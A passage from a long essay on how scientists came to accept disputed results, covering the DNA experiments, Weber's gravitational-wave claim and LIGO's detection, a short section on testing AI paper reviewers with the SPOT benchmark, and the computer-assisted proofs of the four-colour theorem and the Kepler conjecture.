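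Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase labelled phage protein with radioactive sulphur, which DNA does not contain, and phage DNA with radioactive phosphorus, which is practically absent from the protein. They let the phages infect bacteria, then used a kitchen blender to shake off whatever was still stuck to the outside of the cells. The cells could still produce new phages afterwards.

| Share of the original label | Sulphur (protein) | Phosphorus (DNA) |
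|---|---|---|
| Shaken off by the blender | 75% | 15% |
| Found in the new phages | less than 1% | 30% or more |

This experiment separated DNA from protein less cleanly than Avery's work had. A quarter of the sulphur stayed with the cells. Phages are roughly half protein and half DNA, so by these figures nearly a quarter of the phage material left with the cells was protein, although some of that protein may only have been stuck to the cell surface. The figure of less than 1% is stronger evidence, but a protein could direct the production of new phages without becoming part of them. The method also could not detect a protein without sulphur. Later work showed that phages of this kind do inject a little protein along with their DNA.

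Hershey and Chase concluded that the sulphur-containing protein probably had no function inside the cell and that the DNA had "some function", and they advised against drawing further chemical conclusions. But *Rage against the mean*, a 2026 paper about measuring individual phages, still describes the experiment as proof that DNA is the virus's genetic material. The National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery* calls the experiment less carefully conceived and executed than Avery's, but notes that many scientists saw it as the final confirmation.

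Stegenga argues that Hershey and Chase's weaker experiment persuaded more people than Avery's because the context had changed. Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum had shown in 1946 that bacteria exchange genes, so bacteria evidently had them. Hotchkiss had used DNA to transfer penicillin resistance, which made it less likely that transformation was peculiar to capsules. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that the four bases do not occur in equal amounts, which undermined Levene's repeating pattern. If Hershey and Chase had published in 1944, they would probably have faced most of the objections that Avery did.

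The two experiments also supported each other, which makes the blender experiment stronger evidence than its percentages alone would. Stegenga points out that undetected protein was an equal problem for both, so they were not independent checks in that respect. Still, a sceptic now had to suppose that an active protein had survived chloroform and trypsin in Avery's extract, and that another had entered Hershey's bacteria with the DNA. Either could have happened, but it would be a strange coincidence if protein were responsible both times and DNA merely accompanied it.

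The audience probably mattered too. Hershey belonged to the phage group, an informal network of biologists around Delbrück. René Dubos, who had worked with Avery, recalled that some of its members found the chemical approach pedestrian and did not seem able to build much on Avery's experiment. They could build on Hershey's experiment immediately because they were already growing the same virus.

### Seven viruses and one host

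Delbrück and the Italian biologist Salvador Luria had formed the group in 1941. Both were citizens of enemy countries, so the American authorities gave them no war work, which left them time to study phages. Other laboratories were also studying phages, but each tended to collect its own and grow them on its own bacteria. If two laboratories disagreed about how many new phages an infected cell releases, for example, one might have made a mistake, or both might have been right about different viruses.

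In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, and to grow them all on one host, strain B of *E. coli*, under standard conditions. If two laboratories then got different numbers for T2, they could no longer explain the difference by saying they had used different viruses. One of them had made a mistake, or they had overlooked some condition that mattered, and either laboratory could repeat the other's experiment to find out which.

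Avery's system shows how much trouble this saved. Of four variants of his harmless strain, only one responded to the extract. Batches of broth varied unpredictably in whether they allowed transformation, and researchers could tell whether a serum was suitable only by trying it. Avery and colleagues described these difficulties in detail, but a laboratory that failed to repeat their result could still have blamed the strain, the broth or the serum before doubting the claim.

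Sharing viruses was of little use if researchers handled them differently, so in 1945 Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. The course emphasised measurement, and many of the students had trained in physics. They learned to count phages by diluting a sample and spreading it over a layer of bacteria, where each phage kills the bacteria around it and leaves a clear spot. If one millilitre of a sample diluted ten million times produces 50 spots, the original contained 500 million phages per millilitre. Anyone who had taken the course could understand and check such a figure. The field had begun with very few people who could review each other's work, and the course trained more of them.

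The agreement was productive for decades. Asija and Teschke (2018), in *Lessons from bacteriophages part 1*, trace several basic discoveries to these viruses, including Hershey and Chase's experiment with T2 and work on the genetic code with T4. But researchers who all work on the same viruses also miss the same things. All seven phages kill the cells they infect, while some other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium for generations. Delbrück long doubted that this dormancy was real, but André Lwoff and Antoinette Gutmann demonstrated it in Paris in 1950, using a different bacterium and its own phage.

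### Base ratios, two strands and a code

Chargaff had switched his laboratory from fats and proteins to nucleic acids after reading Avery's paper. If Levene had been right, every organism's DNA would contain 25% of each base. Chargaff found that the proportions differ between species, but that the amount of A always roughly equals the amount of T, and G roughly equals C, a pattern he could not explain. In human DNA, for example, A and T each make up about 30% of the bases, and G and C about 20% each.

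James Watson and Francis Crick explained the pattern in 1953 with their model of DNA as a double helix. Each A on one strand pairs with a T on the other, and each G with a C. The bases can come in any order along a strand, so their order can carry information. The pairing also suggested that genes are copied when the two strands separate and each serves as a template for a new partner. If so, every new molecule should contain one old strand and one new one, but at the time nobody knew how to check this.

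Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, used differences in density to track how DNA replicates. They grew *E. coli* strain B for 14 generations on a heavy form of nitrogen, so that practically all its DNA became heavy, and then switched it to ordinary nitrogen. They took samples at intervals and spun the DNA for 20 hours in a solution of caesium chloride, which becomes denser towards the outer end of the centrifuge cell. DNA collects in a band where the solution matches its own density. Heavy and light DNA differ in density by less than 1%, but that was enough to produce separate bands.

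If the cells copy their DNA the way Watson and Crick suggested, every molecule should be half-heavy after one generation, with one heavy strand and one light one. After another generation, half the molecules should be half-heavy and the other half should be light. Other ways of copying would produce different bands.

| How DNA is copied | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
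| Each new molecule gets one old strand | all half-heavy | ½ half-heavy, ½ light |
| The old molecule stays intact | ½ heavy, ½ light | ¼ heavy, ¾ light |
| Old material is scattered through every strand | all half-heavy | all quarter-heavy |
| **Observed** | **all half-heavy** | **½ half-heavy, ½ light** |

The half-heavy band lay 50% (±2%) of the way between the other two. Meselson and Stahl wrote that the results were in "exact accord" with the Watson–Crick model, but emphasised that they had not shown that the two halves were single strands. When heated, the half-heavy DNA separated into a heavy half and a light half. This ruled out a rival scheme of Delbrück's, who submitted the paper to the journal. Salmon DNA did not separate when heated, though, and one explanation they considered was that the Watson–Crick model was incomplete.

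This was a severe test because the prediction was specific and had been made five years earlier. The experiment did not depend on protein-free extracts or on anyone's opinion of Avery. It showed that DNA is copied in the orderly way one would expect of a gene, though it did not prove that genes are made of DNA.

Avery's paper had left open how DNA could specify anything. Biologists worked that out between 1961 and 1966 by deciphering the genetic code, the rules by which the sequence of bases determines the sequence of amino acids in a protein. Crick, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues studied mutants of phage T4 with extra bases. One or two extra bases ruined a gene, but three close together often left it working, which suggested that cells read the bases in groups of three.

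Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei used a chemical method, adding artificial RNA to the contents of broken cells. RNA carries the message from DNA to the cell's protein-making machinery and has the base uracil (U) in place of thymine. RNA made only of U produced a chain of a single amino acid, phenylalanine, so UUU had to stand for phenylalanine. Har Gobind Khorana made RNA with repeating patterns. The sequence UCUCUC… contains two triplets, UCU and CUC, and it produced a chain of alternating serine and leucine. This result didn't show which triplet stood for which amino acid, but Nirenberg and Philip Leder had devised another test, in which single triplets bind the molecule carrying the matching amino acid. UCU bound the one carrying serine.

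The triplet test was sometimes ambiguous because some triplets bind weakly. Khorana's long chains gave clear products, but these could be matched to triplets in several ways. Each method made up for the other's weakness, so their agreement was good evidence. By 1966 biologists had worked out all 64 triplets, 61 of which stand for amino acids and three for "stop".

### Was Avery ignored?

Gunther Stent, a member of the phage group, argued in *Scientific American* in 1972 that Avery's discovery had had little impact on geneticists until 1952. He called it "premature", meaning that no simple series of logical steps connected its implications to what scientists generally accepted at the time. According to UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a book about this idea, Stent thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore such claims. He did not think geneticists had been unaware of Avery's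 discovery or had distrusted it. Also in 1972, H. V. Wyatt argued that Avery's paper had been less well known than people later assumed.

Lederberg disagreed with both. In his *Reply to H. V. Wyatt* (1972), he wrote that Avery's name had become a "household word", so familiar that people often omitted the citation. When he and Tatum presented their work on bacterial genes at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946, the audience kept asking whether their results were just another case of transformation. Later counts support him. Stegenga reports that scientists cited the 1944 paper more than 300 times between 1945 and 1954, although many of the early citations came from people who had worked on transformation. The historian Ute Deichmann took such citations as evidence that scientists in several fields appreciated the work immediately.

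People who cited the paper knew about it but did not necessarily believe it. At the 1946 meeting, one member of the phage group described the transforming substance as a nucleoprotein, and Hershey spoke of the transmission of "genetic material" without saying what it was made of. The Royal Society gave Avery its Copley Medal in 1945 for his work on immunity, and the award citation did not mention DNA. The New York Academy of Medicine honoured the discovery in 1944, but its medal was so obscure that McCarty did not know Avery had won it. Stegenga concludes that the paper was famous, that few people read it as evidence that genes are made of DNA, and that this caution was reasonable until the mid-1950s.

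That seems the best reading of the record. On that reading, part of Stent's idea still holds, because Levene's hypothesis and the doubts about bacterial genes did make the claim hard to connect with accepted knowledge. But if everyone had followed Stent's advice and ignored the claim, Chargaff would not have changed fields, and the evidence against Levene's hypothesis might have come later.

Estimates of how long acceptance took range from eight to fifteen years. In 1956 Lederberg still wrote that the active material was "intimately connected with the stuff of heredity", and he did not say that DNA must make up the genes until his Nobel lecture of 1958. Some leading textbooks still described genes as proteins or nucleoproteins in the early 1960s. Avery had died in 1955 without a Nobel Prize, after 38 nominations. In 1968 Mirsky wrote that scientists had "conclusively" shown DNA to be the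 genetic material 25 years earlier, although he had publicly argued at the time that they had not.

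## Gravitational waves: from a rejected claim to an accepted one

In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time that spread out from violently moving masses, such as colliding stars. His critics came to doubt that his instruments had picked up anything at all, whereas Avery's critics had accepted that his extract transformed the bacteria and argued about which ingredient was responsible. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and understood that they would be extremely weak. Physicists disagreed until the late 1950s about whether they were physically real. Nobody had ever detected one, so there was no known example to test a detector on.

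### Weber's aluminium bars

At the University of Maryland, Weber hung solid aluminium cylinders, about two metres long and one metre across, on steel wires. A passing wave would make a cylinder vibrate about 1,660 times a second, and crystals fixed around its middle would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. The random motion of the aluminium atoms also made the cylinder vibrate, by less than the width of a proton, and the vibration he expected from a wave was not much bigger, so a jump in one cylinder's signal was weak evidence of a wave. Weber therefore moved one cylinder to a laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away, and looked for jumps that occurred in both places within the same half-second.

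In 1969 he reported about two dozen such coincidences in 81 days, according to APS's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*. He calculated that chance would produce some of them only once in hundreds or thousands of years. The next year he reported 311 in seven months, and they seemed to come mostly from the direction of the Milky Way's centre.

The claim was hard to believe from the start. *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010) puts Weber's rate at about 1,000 times what physicists expected from Einstein's theory. Weber's directional evidence was also odd, because his events rose and fell over 24 hours, as if the bars responded only when the centre of the galaxy was on one side of the Earth. Gravitational waves pass through the Earth, so the pattern should have repeated every 12 hours. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared from his data. Still, if Weber was right, Einstein's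 theory might be wrong, so several groups built their own bars to check.

### Why failed replications were not enough

By October 1973 two of these groups had found nothing. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported that Richard Garwin and James Levine at IBM had collected data for 18 days, and Anthony Tyson at Bell Labs for three months. In all, six experiments failed to find Weber's waves.

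Weber could reply that none of them had repeated his experiment exactly. Tyson's bar responded to vibrations of 710 cycles per second, for example, so it might have missed waves that occurred only near Weber's frequency. Other groups used different electronics or different statistical methods. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of the account by the sociologist Harry Collins, says that Weber criticised all six experiments and that his critics found fault with five of them.

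Collins, who had begun interviewing the physicists in 1972, saw a general problem in the dispute and called it the experimenter's regress. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. A good detector gives the right result, registering waves if they are there and nothing if they are not. But physicists don't know which result is right until they have used a good detector. A physicist who copies a new kind of laser doesn't have this problem, because anyone can see whether the laser works.

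Collins argued that the results could not show who was competent, so physicists turned to other criteria. In interviews they mentioned an experimenter's personality, nationality and university, and whether he worked in industry. Collins thought the negative results alone would not have ended the dispute. He gave most of the credit to a physicist he called Q, who published an unusually forceful attack on Weber. A member of Q's group told him that an ordinary paper reporting no signal "would have just sunk without trace".

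### Known pulses and mismatched clocks

Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, holds that the critics had much better evidence than Collins allowed. They had calibrated their bars by feeding in pulses of known energy and showing that the bars could detect them. When the critics analysed these test pulses by Weber's method, they could not find them, and neither could Weber. Inside Science reports that Garwin said the bar he built with Levine was provably more sensitive than Weber's.

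Weber admitted that his critics' method was better at finding short pulses. He concluded that gravitational waves must produce longer ones, which his own method would pick up. The critics then applied his method to their own data and still found nothing, and the British physicist Ronald Drever searched for longer pulses without success. Weber had also suggested that a wave might release energy stored in the metal, which would make a bar far more sensitive than calculated. Drever's group tested this for two months by feeding a bar pulses that were too weak to detect, and none of them became detectable.

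The critics also found mistakes in Weber's analysis. He admitted that a programming error had created false coincidences between his two detectors. Garwin and Levine used a computer simulation to show that an experimenter could produce an apparent effect from pure noise by adjusting the threshold for a "signal" to get the best result. Weber denied doing this, but he had never defined his threshold precisely.

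Weber's most revealing mistake was to find a signal in recordings made four hours apart. Lee and Weber, in *Gravitational Radiation Detector Magnetic Tapes from Rochester and Maryland*, compared a week of recordings from Maryland with supposedly simultaneous ones from David Douglass's group in Rochester, New York. They found 391 coincidences. When they deliberately delayed one set of recordings, they found 338, which they took as the number due to chance. Such a count typically varies by about √338, or 18, so an excess of 53 looked like a real effect. Douglass then revealed that one laboratory had set its clock to Eastern Daylight Time and the other to Greenwich Mean Time, which is four hours ahead. A gravitational wave would travel from Maryland to Rochester in a few thousandths of a second, so the excess could not have been a real effect.

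By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. He published a detailed defence the following year, showing that his excess of coincidences persisted at every threshold he tried, but no one answered it. Franklin thinks the only way to check this defence may have been for Weber to let another physicist reanalyse his data.

### Did the evidence break the circle?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out Franklin's reply to Collins, which is that physicists made a reasoned judgement. Weber's critics had calibrated their instruments, exchanged data and programs, and ruled out a plausible explanation for their failure to see the waves. There is no formal rule for how many errors make a result not credible, but Franklin thinks it was reasonable to reject Weber's result without one.

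Collins answered that calibration assumes the test signal affects the detector as a real signal would. The critics' pulses pushed on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. If the two affect a bar differently, a detector might register one and miss the other. Collins argues that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the test. Franklin grants that this case was unusual, since physicists rarely have reason to doubt that a test signal is a fair substitute for the real one.

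Collins is right about the pulses, but his argument does not apply to the clocks. People who disagree about how a gravitational wave shakes aluminium can still agree that it cannot cause coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. Weber had accidentally tested his method on a case where the right answer was zero, and got 53. This did not prove all his earlier coincidences false, but it removed much of the reason to believe in them. As Feiten notes, the fact that physicists also judged one another by nationality and reputation does not show that they lacked scientific reasons.

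Collins has denied that he thought the critics irrational. His account is strongest in explaining why the dispute lasted so long. Weber could always find some difference between his bar and a rival's, so null results alone might never have settled the dispute.

### Shifting the clock on purpose

LIGO, the observatory that finally detected gravitational waves, has two sites, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana. At each site, a laser beam splits in two and travels along a pair of perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. A gravitational wave stretches one arm and shortens the other, which changes the light where the beams meet again.

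The detectors also pick up many short bursts of noise, called glitches. Physicists cannot shield a detector from gravitational waves to measure the noise alone, so they need another way to find out how often glitches at the two sites coincide by chance.

Suppose Hanford records glitches at 12, 47 and 80 seconds, and Livingston at 20, 47 and 71 seconds. The match at 47 seconds could be a gravitational wave or a coincidence. If we add nine seconds to all the Livingston times, they become 29, 56 and 80. The new match at 80 seconds must be a coincidence, because those two glitches really happened nine seconds apart and a gravitational wave takes at most a hundredth of a second to travel between the sites.

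A single shift gives a poor estimate of how often accidental coincidences happen, but a computer can try a great many shifts. If physicists shift 100 days of data in 1,000 different ways, they get 100,000 days, or about 274 years, in which practically every coincidence is accidental. If three of those coincidences are at least as strong as the candidate being assessed, then coincidences that strong happen by chance about once every 91 years, and the probability of getting one in the 100 real days is about 0.3%.

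Weber used the same idea when he delayed the tapes to get his figure of 338. The method works only if researchers don't adjust the analysis to suit the answer, and LIGO guarded against this more carefully than Weber did. In the 2009–10 run, for instance, the team set aside about a tenth of the data for tuning the search and excluded it when calculating limits on how often waves occur.

Time shifts measure accidental coincidences between unrelated noises, so they would miss a disturbance that affected both sites at once, such as one in the upper atmosphere. LIGO therefore surrounds its detectors with seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and radio receivers to record such disturbances. Time shifts also cannot show whether the analysts would recognise a real wave.

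### The Big Dog

To test that, a small team sometimes planted false signals by moving the detectors' mirrors as a wave would. The analysts knew that this might happen, but not when. In one early round of these "blind injections", the organisers did not disclose whether they had planted any signals, according to *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010).

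According to Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, an automatic message woke Jonah Kanner, a graduate student who had helped build the alert system, in the early hours of 16 September 2010. Both LIGO detectors had recorded what looked like a neutron star spiralling into a black hole. One possible source was in the constellation Canis Major, so physicists called the event the Big Dog. The signal was strong enough to convince nearly everyone that it was either a real gravitational wave or a planted one.

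The team still had to work out how often chance would produce a similar event. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) reports that they began with 100 time shifts. None of the accidental coincidences was as strong as the event, but 100 shifts were only enough to show that chance would produce one that strong less than once in 23 years. They then shifted four months of data by every possible multiple of five seconds, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of data.

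This larger sample contained five coincidences at least as strong as the event, or one every 40,000 years. The search had covered six categories of signal, and a chance coincidence could have appeared in any of them, so the team divided the 40,000 years by six and got a false-alarm rate of about one in 7,000 years.

All five coincidences paired the event's own signal at Hanford with an unrelated glitch at Livingston. These belonged in the estimate of accidental coincidences only if the event was itself noise. So the analysts had to know what the event was before they could calculate exactly how unlikely it was, which is a small version of Collins's regress. When they left out the eight seconds around the event, they found no accidental coincidence as strong. They based their published rate on the calculation that included the five, which made the event look less impressive. In *Gravitational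 waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) cites the planted signals as evidence that such choices cannot be made from data alone. That is true, but here the team could choose the option that counted against its own discovery.

The analysts also investigated a loud glitch at Livingston nine seconds before the end of the signal. The signal was in the detector's sensitive range for less than four seconds, so the glitch came before that period. When the analysts removed the glitch from the data, the signal was still there. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and the collaboration approved it at a meeting in Arcadia, California. According to LIGO, they learned moments later that the signal was artificial.

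The exercise exposed a mistake by the people who had planted the signal. Some of the analysts' estimates of the source's properties had been puzzling, and *Gravitational Waves* (2012) attributes this partly to slightly outdated software used for the injection. But the Big Dog was a single strong signal, so finding it did little to show how many weaker ones the analysts would miss. To measure that, physicists add large numbers of simulated signals to the recorded data, and they use the planted movements of the mirrors to check that the simulations are realistic.

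### September 2015

On 14 September 2015, the upgraded LIGO detectors recorded a signal that reached Livingston about seven milliseconds before Hanford. It lasted about a fifth of a second and rose in pitch, as general relativity predicts for two black holes that spiral together and merge. At its strongest, it changed the length of the four-kilometre arms by about four billionths of a billionth of a metre, several hundred times less than the width of a proton. Abbott and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* that the black holes were 36 and 29 times as massive as the Sun and had merged over a billion light-years away.

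The team shifted 16 days of data about ten million times and found no accidental coincidence as strong as the signal, so it could give only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

| | 2010 planted signal | 2015 detection |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent time in shifted data | 200,000 years | 608,000 years |
| Accidental coincidences at least as strong | 5 | none |
| Categories searched | 6 | 3 |
| False-alarm rate | about 1 in 7,000 years | less than 1 in 203,000 years |
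| Probability of a false alarm in the real data | 7 in 100,000 | less than 2 in 10 million |

That probability, a p-value, corresponds to 5.1 standard deviations. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) later reported 5.3, based on three times as much data. Both figures came from a search that compared the data with about 250,000 predicted wave shapes. Another search, for any burst of energy that appeared at both sites, also found the signal, at 4.6 standard deviations. This second search would have worked even if the predicted shapes had been wrong, but both searches used the same detectors, so neither could rule out a fault in the instruments.

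Other checks addressed that possibility. The team estimated that environmental disturbances at the time could have caused at most 6% of the signal's strength. Physicists also moved the mirrors to imitate the signal and confirmed that their programs could recover it. Nobody had secretly planted the original signal as a test, either. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016) state in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* that that observing run had no blind injections and that none were planned for later runs.

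LIGO announced the discovery in February 2016, five months after the signal arrived. Collins had seen about half a dozen other claims fail since Weber's, and at first he assumed this was another false alarm. Within three days he had started writing a book about the detection. As a sociologist, he still declines to explain its acceptance by saying that the waves are real. But he notes that physicists can now judge the competence of a new experiment by its results, which they couldn't do in Weber's time. If a new detector misses signals that others clearly record, it is probably at fault.

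### Testing AI reviewers on known errors

AI systems that look for mistakes in scientific papers can be tested in much the same way, by giving them papers with known errors and counting how many they find. The SPOT benchmark, introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), does this with real errors rather than planted ones. Each error had been acknowledged by the paper's own authors or described in a retraction notice. The best AI model at the time found 21.1% of them.

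In 2026 Google tested newer models on SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, using only errors in equations and proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single request to a model found more than half of them. Google compares this with the earlier 21.1%, but that was the best score on the whole benchmark, which consists largely of other problems, such as duplicated figures, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of papers. Ma (2026) cites such benchmarks as evidence that AI tools still miss too many errors to filter the literature.

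SPOT also includes only errors that somebody had already noticed, and errors that everyone has missed may be harder to find. Testers could plant subtler errors in sound papers, but Collins's objection to the test pulses would apply here too, because an invented error may not resemble the mistakes scientists actually make.

A high detection rate is not enough, since a reviewer who objected to every line would find every error. LIGO's physicists used planted signals to learn what they would miss, and time shifts to learn how often they would mistake noise for a signal. False alarms are harder to measure in AI reviews. SPOT's creators warn that its papers may contain errors nobody has recorded, so an objection counted as a false alarm may be correct. They recommend that experts check what the models flag. To measure the false-alarm rate properly, testers would need papers they knew were free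 of errors, which few fields can supply.

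## Computer proofs: the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

LIGO's physicists announced their discovery because the probability of a false alarm was less than 2 in 10 million. To accept a theorem, mathematicians usually expect a proof that a competent reader can go through step by step, rather than a probability. In July 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, announced a proof that no reader could go through, because part of it consisted of about 1,200 hours of computer calculation.

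They had proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border always have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and touching at a point does not count as sharing a border. Francis Guthrie suggested this in 1852, after noticing that four colours were enough for the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and no one pointed out that it was wrong until 1890, as Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

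### A list that no map can avoid

Appel and Haken's proof, like Kempe's, starts by assuming that the theorem is false, so that some maps need five colours. Take one with as few countries as possible, which means that four colours are enough for every smaller map. Suppose it contains a country with only three neighbours. If we merge this country into one of its neighbours, we get a smaller map, which we can colour with four colours. We can then restore the country and give it a colour that its neighbours don't use. The original map is now coloured with four colours, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

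A smallest counterexample therefore cannot contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument of this kind rules it out. To prove the theorem, it is enough to find a list of reducible arrangements such that every map contains at least one of them.

Kempe's list was very short. We need only consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every corner, counting the area outside the map as a country. If we give each country a score of six minus the number of its borders, a formula of Euler's implies that the scores add up to 12. The faces of a cube, for instance, form a map of six countries with four borders each, and 6 × (6 − 4) = 12. Because the total is positive, at least one country has a positive score, and therefore five borders or fewer. Kempe dealt correctly with countries with up to four neighbours. For five, he swapped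 colours in one part of the map and then in another, and overlooked that the first swap can spoil the second.

Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbours by a long list of larger arrangements of countries, called configurations. They used a method of the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch that moves parts of countries' scores to other countries by fixed rules. The total stays at 12, so some country must end up with a positive score. Appel and Haken chose the rules so that one of the listed configurations always appears near such a country. Wilson reports in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* that they used 487 rules and worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand. The list they published in December 1977 had 1,482 configurations.

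The computer had to show that each configuration was reducible. It tested whether each possible colouring of the ring of countries around the configuration could be extended to the countries inside, if necessary after colour swaps like Kempe's. The largest rings had 14 countries and almost 200,000 colourings. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take someone about five years of full-time work.

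### What the referees could check

The two referees were among the people best qualified to check the proof. Frank Allaire, who had been months away from finishing a proof of his own, checked the computer part. Jean Mayer checked the part done by hand, and Appel spent much of a sabbatical in Montpellier going through it with him. The referees could judge the methods, but nobody could follow the computer's calculations line by line.

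Before Appel and Haken announced the proof, Appel's daughter Laurel read the 700 pages of handwork and found about 800 mistakes. Most were misprints, and she corrected all but 50 herself. Repairing the rest took five days. Haken found this reassuring because it showed that they could easily replace a faulty configuration, though this only helped with mistakes that somebody had found.

In the early 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, wrote a master's thesis for which he checked about 40% of the part of the proof done by hand. He found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct, and rumours spread that the whole proof was wrong. Appel and Haken replied in 1986, and in 1989 they published a book that corrected all the known errors. Wilson writes that nobody has found any other significant error in the proof.

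Schmidt's check suggests that the hand calculations deserved more doubt than the computer's work, although people had expected the computer to be the problem. Appel recalled that at an early lecture on the proof, listeners over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct.

### Did the proof bring experiment into mathematics?

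In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepted the proof of the four-colour theorem would have to change the meaning of "proof". *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. A traditional proof is convincing, can in principle be written out in formal logic, and is surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it themselves. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians believed it because they trusted the computer, and that trust came from experience with machines. Tymoczko concluded that an experiment filled a gap in the proof, and that this was the first theorem people knew *a posteriori*, or partly through experience.

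The philosopher Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. He argued that a good mathematician's complicated proof is not a different kind of proof just because others cannot follow it, and that the same holds for a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that calculation has always had an empirical side, since people who do long sums rely on their own accuracy. Edward Swart, who had worked on the problem with Allaire, argued in 1980 that it is reasonable to regard every mathematical truth as *a priori*, however people reach it, and pointed out that people get tired and computers do not.

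Proofs can also be unsurveyable without computers. Baker (2020), in *Notes to Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*, gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra. The proof took many mathematicians decades and runs to thousands of pages, which no one person can effectively survey.

Teller is right about what a proof is, but his reply doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe a proof they can't follow. Detlefsen and Luker's point seems more useful. If human checking is fallible too, the computer does not introduce a new kind of doubt, and mathematicians can ask how often each kind of check goes wrong. The logician Dag Prawitz took a similar view. He agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only *a posteriori*, but thought that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

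Still, unlike an ordinary experiment, Appel and Haken's computer checked every case on a finite list, so if it made no mistakes, nothing remained to be tested. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, contrasts computer proofs with the numerical calculations that suggested the Riemann hypothesis was true. Those calculations could cover only some of infinitely many cases.

### Writing the proof again

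Mathematicians can respond to such doubts as experimenters do, by repeating the work. In 1993 Robertson, Sanders and two colleagues tried to read Appel and Haken's proof and soon gave up. Testing the configurations would have meant typing nearly 1,500 diagrams into a computer. The part done by hand worried them more, because as far as they knew nobody had independently checked all of it. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) announced a simpler proof, which they published in full in 1997. It used the same general approach, with 633 configurations and 32 rules, and a computer could check both parts in a few hours.

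This was a better replication than running the old programs again. For the reducible configurations, the team wrote two separate programs and compared their intermediate results. Two of Thomas's students independently verified the computer work, and a student in another group confirmed both parts with his own programs. An error in one program was therefore unlikely to go unnoticed. But everyone still had to trust the hardware and the compilers, as Robertson and colleagues acknowledged. They thought the same computer error on every run was far less likely than a human error in checking that many cases.

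Gonthier's *Formal Proof* describes a different weakness, which is that running a program many times does not reveal the programmer's mistakes. Separately written programs help, but their programmers may misunderstand the mathematics in the same way. The computer scientist John McCarthy had proposed in his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that mathematicians solve this by proving the program correct and having another program check that proof.

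### Twelve referees and a pile of oranges

By then a second computer proof was causing even more trouble. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and his student Sam Ferguson announced a proof.

Their proof resembles Appel and Haken's in outline. They first show that a counterexample would have to include a ball with an unusual arrangement of close neighbours. A computer then lists the possible patterns of neighbours, several thousand in the original proof, and rules them out one at a time. Ruling them out requires many inequalities to hold at every point in a continuous range, so testing individual points is not enough.

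The programs used interval arithmetic, which tracks a range of values instead of a single number. Suppose we want to show that x is always larger than arctan x when x is between 1 and 2. Over that range, arctan x lies between 0.78 and 1.11. Subtracting the largest possible arctan x from the smallest possible x gives 1 − 1.11 = −0.11, which is negative, so it doesn't prove the claim. If we split the range at 1.5, the same calculation gives about 0.02 for the lower half and 0.39 for the upper half. Both are positive, so x is larger than arctan x over the whole range. The programs did this with functions of up to six variables, using better approximations that required fewer splits.

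The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, writes that they went on for years until they "became exhausted and quit". According to Discover magazine, the panel had spent five years on the proof by the spring of 2003. It said it was 99% certain that the proof was correct, but it could not certify all the calculations. Every specific claim the referees had examined was essentially right. The proof did not appear in full until 2006, and the journal's editors adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs under which they would not necessarily check the code line by line, but would examine what the authors had done to prevent errors.

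In most sciences 99% certainty would be excellent, but mathematicians build theorems on earlier theorems, so the risk of error accumulates. If an argument relied on 100 theorems, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that all were right would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The referees' 99% was also a judgement, and nobody had recorded how often panels that felt 99% certain turned out to be right.

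In January 2003 Hales announced a project to write out the whole proof so that a computer could check every step. He called it Flyspeck, a word that contains the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". He says he started it out of frustration, to bypass the referees, although he also expected such proofs to become important in mathematics.

### How a proof assistant works

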